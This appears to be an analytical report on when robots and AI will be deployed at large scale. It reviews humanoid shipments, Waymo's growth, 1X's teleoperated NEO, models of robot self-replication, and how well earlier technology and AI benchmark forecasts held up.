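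The note estimates the first doubling time in two ways. US manufacturing adds about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of factories and machines it uses. If all that output went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI systems that managed factories better than people do might shorten this to a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked round the clock and was twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would repay a price of $100,000 in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because new factories would also be needed, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. It then shortens the estimate again because AI would replace the engineers and managers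 whose pay is part of the price. Its final estimate, in the appendix, is "a few years, rather than months or decades". By comparison, the last doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Growth would also accelerate, because experience makes robots cheaper. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first three doublings last a year each, the next three take half a year each and the three after that a quarter of a year each. The total of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years never exceeds six, however many doublings there are. A real economy can't grow without limit in six years, so the model must fail before then. Forethought names energy as the final limit and suggests, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

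The argument assumes that AI can already control a robot's body as well as people control theirs, that such AI is cheap and plentiful, and that robots have taken over every physical job in the supply chain. It therefore can't be used to predict when robots will become capable. By Denain and Rivière's figures, making 10 million humanoids a year takes at most 120,000 factory staff, whom companies could probably hire. Gearboxes and buildings are scarcer than assembly workers, so robots that only assemble other robots would do little to raise output at first. The feedback becomes strong once robots also make the gearboxes, machine tools and factories.

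### Who buys humanoids now

Estimates of current humanoid robot shipments differ, mostly because firms define "humanoid" differently. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026), while IDC (2026) counted over 18,000. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 19,100, which is fairly close to Counterpoint Research's 22,000. An industry report in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) claims twice as many for China alone. The independent firms' figures are the better guide because they agree reasonably well with one another.

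More than 85 percent of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC. Counterpoint Research gives a more detailed breakdown for the first half of 2026.

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance; data production and research | Over 60% |
| Service and guidance, including shops | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
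| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

Smart Analytics Global instead finds that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70 percent. The most likely explanation is that it counts robots rented for shows as commercial. That is correct, but most deployment forecasts are about other kinds of work.

Some robots are in regular use. The Chinese company Galbot runs robots in pharmacies with the delivery firm Meituan, and IT之家 reports that the project has gone from a pilot to daily operation. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Its wheeled G2 robot loads machines and assembles parts at two Chinese suppliers of electronics and car components. UBTECH now aims to ship 5,000 of its factory humanoids in 2026, up from an earlier target of 2,000 to 3,000. But Counterpoint Research still describes the use of robots in manufacturing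 and logistics as at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

A maker can earn a profit before its robots do much productive work. Unitree, the second-largest maker, earned a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its customers mostly order small batches for research and entertainment, so its success supports the production trend but is little evidence about demand from factories.

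Safety rules can also delay deployment. The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, developed around arms bolted to the floor, and stopping the motors usually makes these safe. A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power, and may fall on someone. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. In the meantime, a factory can keep a humanoid behind a barrier, but it then loses much of the benefit of a machine that can work wherever people do.

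Trade policy may matter more in the short run. Hindustan Times reports that the United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids over data security. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. American buyers would have to turn to makers such as Tesla and Figure, which each shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Worldwide production figures would then greatly overstate how many robots American companies could buy.

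### Home robots and their remote operators

1X's NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a general-purpose robot for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft body that should do less harm if it bumps into someone. The company says customers pre-ordered its entire first year's output, over 10,000 robots, in five days. When the factory opened in April 2026, its robots were going to 1X's laboratory and internal home tests, and the first customer deliveries were planned for later that year. 1X plans to be able to build over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

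1X's robot NEO can do little by itself. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says NEO is limited to simple actions such as opening a door, and suggests that a task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. For anything else, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot from the United States. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes an early press trial in which a person controlled every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X will block cooking entirely at first.

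The sessions also produce training data from real homes, which 1X hopes will let NEO do the same chores with less help later. This is an attempt to solve the chicken-and-egg problem in robot data, but it means 1X must hire more operators as more owners book sessions. Suppose each of 10,000 owners books two hours a week. If each operator works 40 hours a week, 1X would need 500 operators, and for 100,000 owners it would need 5,000. At $25 an hour per operator, the sessions would cost about $217 of each $499 monthly subscription. 1X can therefore grow as fast as it can build robots only if NEO quickly becomes more independent. Forecasts should account for the weekly hours of remote control per robot, which sales figures don't include.

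### Waymo, a learned robot in commercial service

Waymo's cars are the clearest case of robots with learned behaviour doing paid work in public at scale. The company sold 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026). Weekly rides therefore doubled every six to seven months, about as fast as humanoid production. Waymo had about 3,000 cars by then, so each gave around 24 rides a day. Bloomberg figures cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) add up to over 3,600 cars in September, a third of them in San Francisco. By the end of October, Waymo operated in 15 American cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

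Waymo's growth has been slower where its service is older. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses reports to the state regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year before, a doubling time of about 20 months. Rides in the third quarter were 3 percent lower than in the second, a dip that coincided with Waymo keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months. Extending the national trend of 2024 to early 2026 would have badly overestimated rides in California that summer.

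Waymo's ridership has not grown in proportion to its fleet. The company drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but the share driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing to open new areas. The regulator approved a large expansion in August, and Waymo said it would proceed gradually.

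Waymo's cars still need human help, but far less than NEO does. Staff helped remotely in about 4 stops per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile did not change between the two quarters. Collisions, which include any contact, however slight, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

Commercial service has also not yet been profitable. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss may be smaller. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 900 times as many trips. Even a robot that works well and has paying customers can remain a small part of its market for years.

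### How far robots are from the yardstick

Waymo's cars do not count towards the yardstick of a million general-purpose robots bought each year for productive work, because they only drive. A generous count of humanoids includes every one shipped for service, manufacturing or logistics. These made up 37 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 8,100 robots, a rate of about 16,000 a year. The yardstick is about 60 times higher. Under the threshold formula, purchases would reach it in 3.5 years if they double every seven months, or in 6 years if they double every year.

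Counting only robots for manufacturing and logistics gives about 8,000 a year, or one 125th of the yardstick of a million a year. Reaching a million a year would then take about four years at the faster growth rate and seven at the slower one. Even this count is probably too high, since it includes robots in pilot projects and robots that only ever do one job, although it may miss some wheeled robots that the research firms don't classify as humanoids. Making a million robots a year would also take more reducers than the present supply provides.

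Factories have bought conventional industrial robots since the 1960s and installed just over 600,000 in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. China accounted for 59 percent of the 2025 installations. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, installations would pass a million around 2032. A forecast that general-purpose robots will reach a million a year by 2030 therefore implies that they will outsell conventional industrial robots within four years.

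## How earlier forecasts turned out

One way to judge a forecast of a million general-purpose robots a year by 2030 is to check how similar forecasts turned out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the slower rate pessimists predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* largely supports this, except on revenue. A stronger claim is that forecasters have mostly expected test scores to rise later than they did and deployment to happen sooner than it did.

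### Moravec's computers and his robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts on the growth of computing power. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Extending the trend in computing power per dollar, he expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s.

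The hardware Moravec forecast arrived about on time. A graphics card that costs around 2,000 dollars can now do about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers, although these are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only five years.

Moravec forecast general-purpose robots too early. In *Robot* (1999), he expected the first "universal" robots by 2010. They would need about 3 billion instructions a second, have roughly the mental powers of a lizard and do a variety of simple chores. Desktop processors passed that speed before 2010, but the household robots that sold in large numbers that year were single-purpose machines such as vacuum cleaners. Moravec extrapolated the hardware well, but processor speed did not determine when general-purpose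 robots would appear. Nobody then had the recordings or pre-trained models that robot policies now learn from.

### How errors grow with the forecasting horizon

Many trends are less steady than Moravec's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far extrapolations of technology costs miss. Their basic model is a random walk with drift, applied to the logarithm of the cost:

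log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock is anything that makes one year unusual, such as a shortage of materials. In this model, the cost does not return to its old trend line afterwards. The next change starts from wherever the cost has ended up, so shocks accumulate. A forecaster takes the average change over the last m years and extends it for τ years. The expected squared error, on the logarithmic scale, is

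K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from future shocks, whose variances add up. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the average change from only m years. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and its error repeats in each of the τ years forecast, which multiplies the variance by τ².

The table uses K = 0.15, the value for solar panels.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 33 years of data |
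|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.5 | Factor of 2.3 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the data goes back, the two terms are equal. Beyond that, the mistaken growth rate causes most of the error. This matters for robots because their records are short. The doubling time for humanoid production is based on three yearly changes, between 2022 and 2025. If a forecaster extends that trend six years, to 2031, two thirds of the expected squared error comes from error in the growth rate.

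Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They made forecasts from each past year using only the five latest changes, then compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. Squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually fast progress tend to cluster. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

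Dividing a forecast's error by the yearly rate of improvement gives the error in its date. Dates forecast from steep trends are only slightly more accurate than those from gentle ones, because technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, almost in proportion. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies that a ten-year forecast based on 33 years of data typically misses its date by about 3.5 years if the cost falls 10 percent a year, and by about 3 years if it falls 40 percent a year.

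These results apply to technologies that a forecaster already knows are improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. For decades, experts had underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three. A forecaster who expects a new product to get cheaper has no record yet to show which group it belongs to.

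Using production figures instead of dates doesn't solve the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, the method behind Todd's robot prices. The two mostly missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Tests of mathematics and general knowledge

The best-documented forecasts of test scores began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned them on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022)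 reports the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They had not expected it to pass 50 percent until 2025. The record score came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the date the forecasts were for. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent and the forecast would have been too high. Whether a forecast for a single date turns out too high or too low can therefore be partly luck, although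 the 2025 forecast would soon have looked far too cautious either way.

Better-paid forecasters made the same mistake. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about 2,500 dollars to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They gave it only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the score Minerva reached in 2022. Looking at progress on other new benchmarks, as a reader of Steinhardt's post suggested, might have helped. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

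Forecasts improved once people had seen such a jump. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the score on MATH reached 69.6 percent, slightly below his middle estimate, and that the score on MMLU was somewhat above his middle estimate for that test. The public forecasting platform Metaculus was slightly more accurate than he was. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a middle estimate of 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining the strengths of two existing models should give 74.2 percent.

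He also checked his reasoning. He had thought a few separate improvements might add 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of those improvements happened, but he had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data.

David Owen of Epoch AI tested predictions based on compute rather than judgement. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), he extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in training compute, which takes about 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points, and those for individual tasks were off by about 18. A forecaster can thus predict a broad average fairly well without knowing when a model will master a particular skill. These figures are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the predictions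 were too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares specialists with "superforecasters", people who had done well on many kinds of earlier forecasting questions. The two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions on subjects from AI to renewable energy. But both underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuaLITY, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

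The superforecasters' first estimates were especially low. Around the time Google announced that it had reached 50 percent on MATH, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

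### Forecasts for 2025

By 2025, forecasts no longer erred clearly in one direction. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had followed its organiser, AI Digest, online. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
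| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps partly because of faults in the test. Epoch AI assumed that 5 to 10 percent of the questions were faulty, and so doubted that they had held scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59 percent of them. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, enough to make a score of 88 percent hard to reach legitimately.

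Across these five tests and the four from 2022, progress exceeded the forecast seven times out of nine, twice only narrowly. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, seven or more would fall above it about 9 percent of the time. The evidence that the forecasts tend to be too low is even weaker than that figure suggests, because one new training method can raise several scores at once.

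The best-known forecast to run late is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same writers, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so progress forecast to take a year would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted a top score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Compute grew mostly on schedule, except possibly the compute used for the largest training run.

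The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so weighting every prediction equally raises the average pace from about 65 to 75 percent. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve they use, because progress was slightly faster than the central path of the scenario's model but only two thirds as fast as the original published curve, which contained an error.

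Forecasters underestimated revenue, which is a measure of deployment. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was 16 billion dollars, and the result was 30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting total of 4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about 6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure would have produced a forecast of about 22 billion, removing roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting 18 billion dollars for its leading company, compared with an actual figure of about 20 billion for OpenAI.

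### Promises of self-driving cars

Most promises to deliver self-driving cars by a particular date failed. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars in commercial ride services by 2021, but it did not. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not reach that number.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, revisits his list of 20 predictions about driverless cars, made by senior executives around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. The failures aren't independent, since the executives worked on the same problem and watched one another. The count also depends on Brooks's strict definition of driverless, which excludes cars that a person can advise remotely, such as Waymo's. Under a looser definition, some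 promises of a driverless taxi service came true several years late.

More recent targets show how much depends on who sets them. Brooks's account supplies the targets and the 2025 outcomes in the table.

| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Cut within about a month to a doubling of a fleet of 30 |
| Tesla: robotaxis in six more cities | End of 2025 | In service in none of them |
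| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Met |
| Waymo: five more cities, for a total of ten | End of 2026 | Beaten, with 15 cities by the end of October |

Tesla set its target of 500 cars in October, less than three months before the deadline, so a long horizon cannot explain the miss. Waymo had already run a service in three cities before it promised more, so meeting its targets meant repeating a process it had carried out before. A forecaster can give such a target much more weight than a company's first promise about a product that doesn't work yet.

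### Brooks's own forecasts

Rodney Brooks has also graded himself every year since 2018, when he published dated forecasts about cars, robots and spaceflight. He says they have held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers had called them pessimistic. For example, he wrote that electric cars would make up 30 percent of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

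Most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. These are easier to get right than forecasts of a specific date, because they fail only if the event comes sooner and still count as correct if it comes ten years later or never. His scorecard is therefore good evidence that many things took longer than enthusiasts expected, but weaker evidence that he knew how long they would take.

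In 2018, he predicted that researchers would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that someone would already have published papers about it. Language models fit that description, though he says he had no idea what the thing would be. He was most clearly too cautious about taxis, expecting a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032. Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco by 2024, but he does not count it because people help the cars remotely and the choice of stopping places is more limited than with a human driver.

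In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks graded seven more forecasts in mid-2026, some before their dates had arrived. He declared that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he agreed to count services with remote help for this forecast. If he also counted such services for the 2032 taxi forecast, he would probably have to mark it as eight years too pessimistic.

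Two of the seven forecasts were about robots. One was that no robot in regular use before 2028 would physically assist elderly people with several tasks, and the other was that none would carry a parcel from a van through a front door. He called both correct because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. That judgement is reasonable, but it is still partly a forecast because he made it before the 2028 deadline.

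### Humanoids and household tasks

Tesla's targets for its humanoid robot, Optimus, have fared like those for its taxis. In 2021, Musk said the company would probably have a prototype the next year, and Tesla showed one on schedule in September 2022. In early 2025, he said the company aimed to build at least 5,000 of the robots that year. Tesla shipped at most a few hundred, and in January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and not yet in significant use in Tesla's own factories.

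Outside analysts did better at forecasting production. In April 2025, Bank of America forecast that makers would ship 18,000 humanoids worldwide that year. Later counts range from about 13,000 to just over 18,000. The forecast was made less than a year ahead and covered all shipments, most of which went to shows, schools and laboratories. To forecast how many humanoids would be in productive use, analysts would also have had to estimate what share of shipments would be used that way.

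Forecasters with no financial stake in a product can still be wrong. Brooks describes a 2022 report in which the data company PitchBook forecast that electric air taxis would earn 1.5 billion dollars in 2025. He puts actual revenue from passenger flights at zero.

The same researchers have occasionally forecast progress in both robots and language models, which makes the comparison fairer. In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, helped survey machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. Grace and colleagues report the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018).

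| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | Not reached by then |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good grade | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |

Both robot milestones came later than forecast, and the writing milestone came earlier. The laundry question set a high standard because it required a robot to work as fast as a person. 1X's NEO did not reach that speed even when a person controlled it. Three milestones are a small sample, but the difference between the robot and writing results here cannot come from comparing company executives with professional forecasters.

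### How selection affects the record

People remember bold forecasts that failed. If 100 forecasts gave dates for deployment, 50 of them too early and 50 too late, and writers kept repeating 40 of the early ones but only 10 of the late ones, then 80 percent of the forecasts readers heard about would be too early, even though the forecasters had no bias.

Brooks's list of executives' predictions avoids part of this problem because he collected them before most fell due. But he collected them to show how confident the industry was, so he had little reason to include cautious ones. The executives also had reasons to name early dates, which can help sell a product or raise money even if the company privately expects a delay. Brooks notes that many Tesla buyers paid for driving software in the hope that their cars would soon earn money as taxis. Counting the executives' dates as sincere forecasts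 therefore overstates how badly engineers judged the problem.

The annual State of AI Report makes about ten forecasts for the following year and later grades them all, which gives a fairer record than selected examples. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These grades are the report's own, and the totals don't show whether the wrong forecasts were too early or too late.

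Scoring only finished questions creates another bias. If someone predicts that AI will win a mathematics gold medal in 2035 and it happens in 2025, the forecast already counts as too late, but if progress had been slow, the question would still be open and the forecast couldn't yet count as too early. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Questions with fixed dates, such as those about MATH scores in a particular June, don't have this problem.

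For robots, the bias can run the other way. Until a milestone is reached, only forecasts with early dates can have failed. A researcher who in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry at human speed by 2022 was wrong, but a forecast of 2040 can't be judged yet. The missed dates show that the optimists were wrong, but not how far off the typical forecast was.

There is also evidence that forecasters did not generally underestimate progress in test scores, even before 2022. A reply to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. The MATH and MMLU tests became famous partly because the forecasts for them missed so badly. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) could use only 69 of the tournament's 111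 questions because the others did not yet have a clear answer.

With these allowances, the claim about deployment holds for robots and driverless cars, where even forecasters with no commercial interest were sometimes years too early. It fails for language models, whose revenue grew faster than a group of enthusiasts expected. The claim about test scores fits 2021 and 2022 but not 2025, when forecasters had more past results to extrapolate from and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace. Forecasters have already largely corrected the error behind the MATH miss, so it is no longer a reason to move every test-score date earlier.

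Scorecards also leave out surprises that nobody tried to forecast. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks says he did not foresee that growth, but it does not count against him because he had made no prediction about the rocket.

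## Present forecasts of when large-scale deployment will come

Hardly any open forecasts use the measures of large-scale deployment defined at the start of this report. Most predict a capability, such as building a computer, or something easy to count, such as shipments of humanoids. Deriving a deployment date from them requires further assumptions.

### Language models

ChatGPT already meets the criterion for reach, so the remaining question is when more than half of firms will use language models. Extending the Census series put that at the end of 2028, a year later, or never, depending on the assumed maximum share of firms that will ever use them. The better-known forecasts are about what the models will be able to do, and they differ by decades.

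Much of the difference between forecasts comes from definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the 50 percent date for fully automating every occupation was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every job.

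Forecasts also depend on who answers. In the AI Digest survey described earlier, half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2030. The two surveys defined this milestone in nearly the same way, so most of the 17-year gap between their forecasts must come from who answered and from progress between the surveys.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, concerns something narrower than large-scale deployment, a system that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. Such a system could transform AI research without more businesses in other industries adopting AI. The scenario places it in March 2027, though its writers' median dates were somewhat later. They estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continues, an event due two years after April 2025 would arrive in about May 2028.

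Forecasts also differ in their assumptions and definitions. Whitfill and colleagues' date of 2033 for month-long software tasks assumes that compute growth slows and that AI systems don't take over AI research, whereas *AI 2027* assumes that AI systems do take over that research. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system covers robotics as well as language models, because the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car.

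Epoch AI makes the most cautious claim, that growth in compute, data and investment can continue to 2030. It says the most credible causes of a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Automated research could instead push progress above the trend.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date or share | Method | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
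| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI does all programming at an AI company | March 2027 in the scenario | Trends and judgement | 2, performance |
| AI Digest respondents | For 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 | Judgement | 3, reliability |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | The same | 2047 | Judgement | 3, reliability |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 | Judgement | 3, reliability |
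| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | Month-long software tasks, half the time | 2033 | Trend adjusted for slower compute | 1, inputs |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Growth in inputs remains feasible | To 2030 | Trends, checked for limits | 1, inputs |
| OECD | 2026 | Share of firms in member countries using AI | About 45% in 2030 | Projection of adoption | 4, deployment |

### What forecasters expect robots to do

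Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of questions about robots alongside Denain and Rivière's production study. The Metaculus user exmateriae posted the questions. In mid-October 2026, forecasters expected commercially available robots to build IKEA furniture on their own by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to build a small house by August 2032.

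Only 16 to 32 people had answered each of these questions. In June, Metaculus' question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had 19 forecasters and an estimate of August 2030. By October, it had 23 forecasters and the estimate had moved six months earlier. The new forecasters may explain that shift just as well as progress in robots.

A forecast for a reliable general household robot is closer to a forecast of deployment. In October 2025, the Metaculus (2024) estimate was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. However, forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected customers to buy 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Both forecasts could be right if millions of households buy robots that still need a remote operator. More likely, the forecasts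 are inconsistent because two small groups made them without comparing their assumptions.

Forecasts about price have changed faster. In July 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74 percent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost under $20,000, up from about 45 percent the previous October. Such a robot could still be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

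About 40 percent of executives in a Goldman Sachs survey expect general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of workflows within three to five years (reported in 龙, *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*). But few organisations have started using humanoids. In a Capgemini study, 3 percent were expanding humanoid deployments across several sites or operations, and another 9 percent reported limited use (cited in Laurente-Ticong, *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*).

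Companies' targets are earlier than most outside forecasts. Tesla plans to start selling Optimus to the public at the end of 2027, but in October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) estimated that sales to American consumers would start in May 2029. Most other American developers aim to produce 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year, according to Laurente-Ticong. A company can meet such a target without finding a productive use for every robot.

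Jacob Rintamaki made one of the boldest claims about capability at the start of 2026, arguing in *The One Nine Thesis* that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed with at least 90 percent general-purpose reliability in the real world. He pointed out that developers could scale several things at once, including simulation, human video, teleoperation and computation during use. 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought some of these inputs could grow more than a hundredfold within the year.

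Rintamaki was right that the inputs could grow, but the best models from Dyna Robotics and Xiaomi still scored only 53 and 79 percent in their makers' own tests. Epoch AI reviewed robot capabilities and found that most industrial and household tasks are not in commercial deployment, that robots are often three to ten times slower than people, and that adapting to new settings is the main bottleneck. With the year almost over, Rintamaki's claim looks wrong for general work, although Generalist AI reports 99 percent on a few selected tasks. He called the available tests primitive, so nobody can score his claim exactly. Even a robot that succeeded 90 percent of the time would fail about once a day if a household gave it ten chores daily.

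Rodney Brooks is much more pessimistic. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicted that the dexterity of deployable robots would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. He could be right even if robots reach the yardstick much sooner, because moving boxes and stocking simple shelves need little dexterity.

### The banks' humanoid forecasts

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for 2035 twice.

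| Forecast | Market in 2035 | Shipments in 2035 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year before the 2024 revision | $6 billion | About 350,000 | No figure |
| January 2024 | $38 billion | 1.4 million | Over 250,000 |
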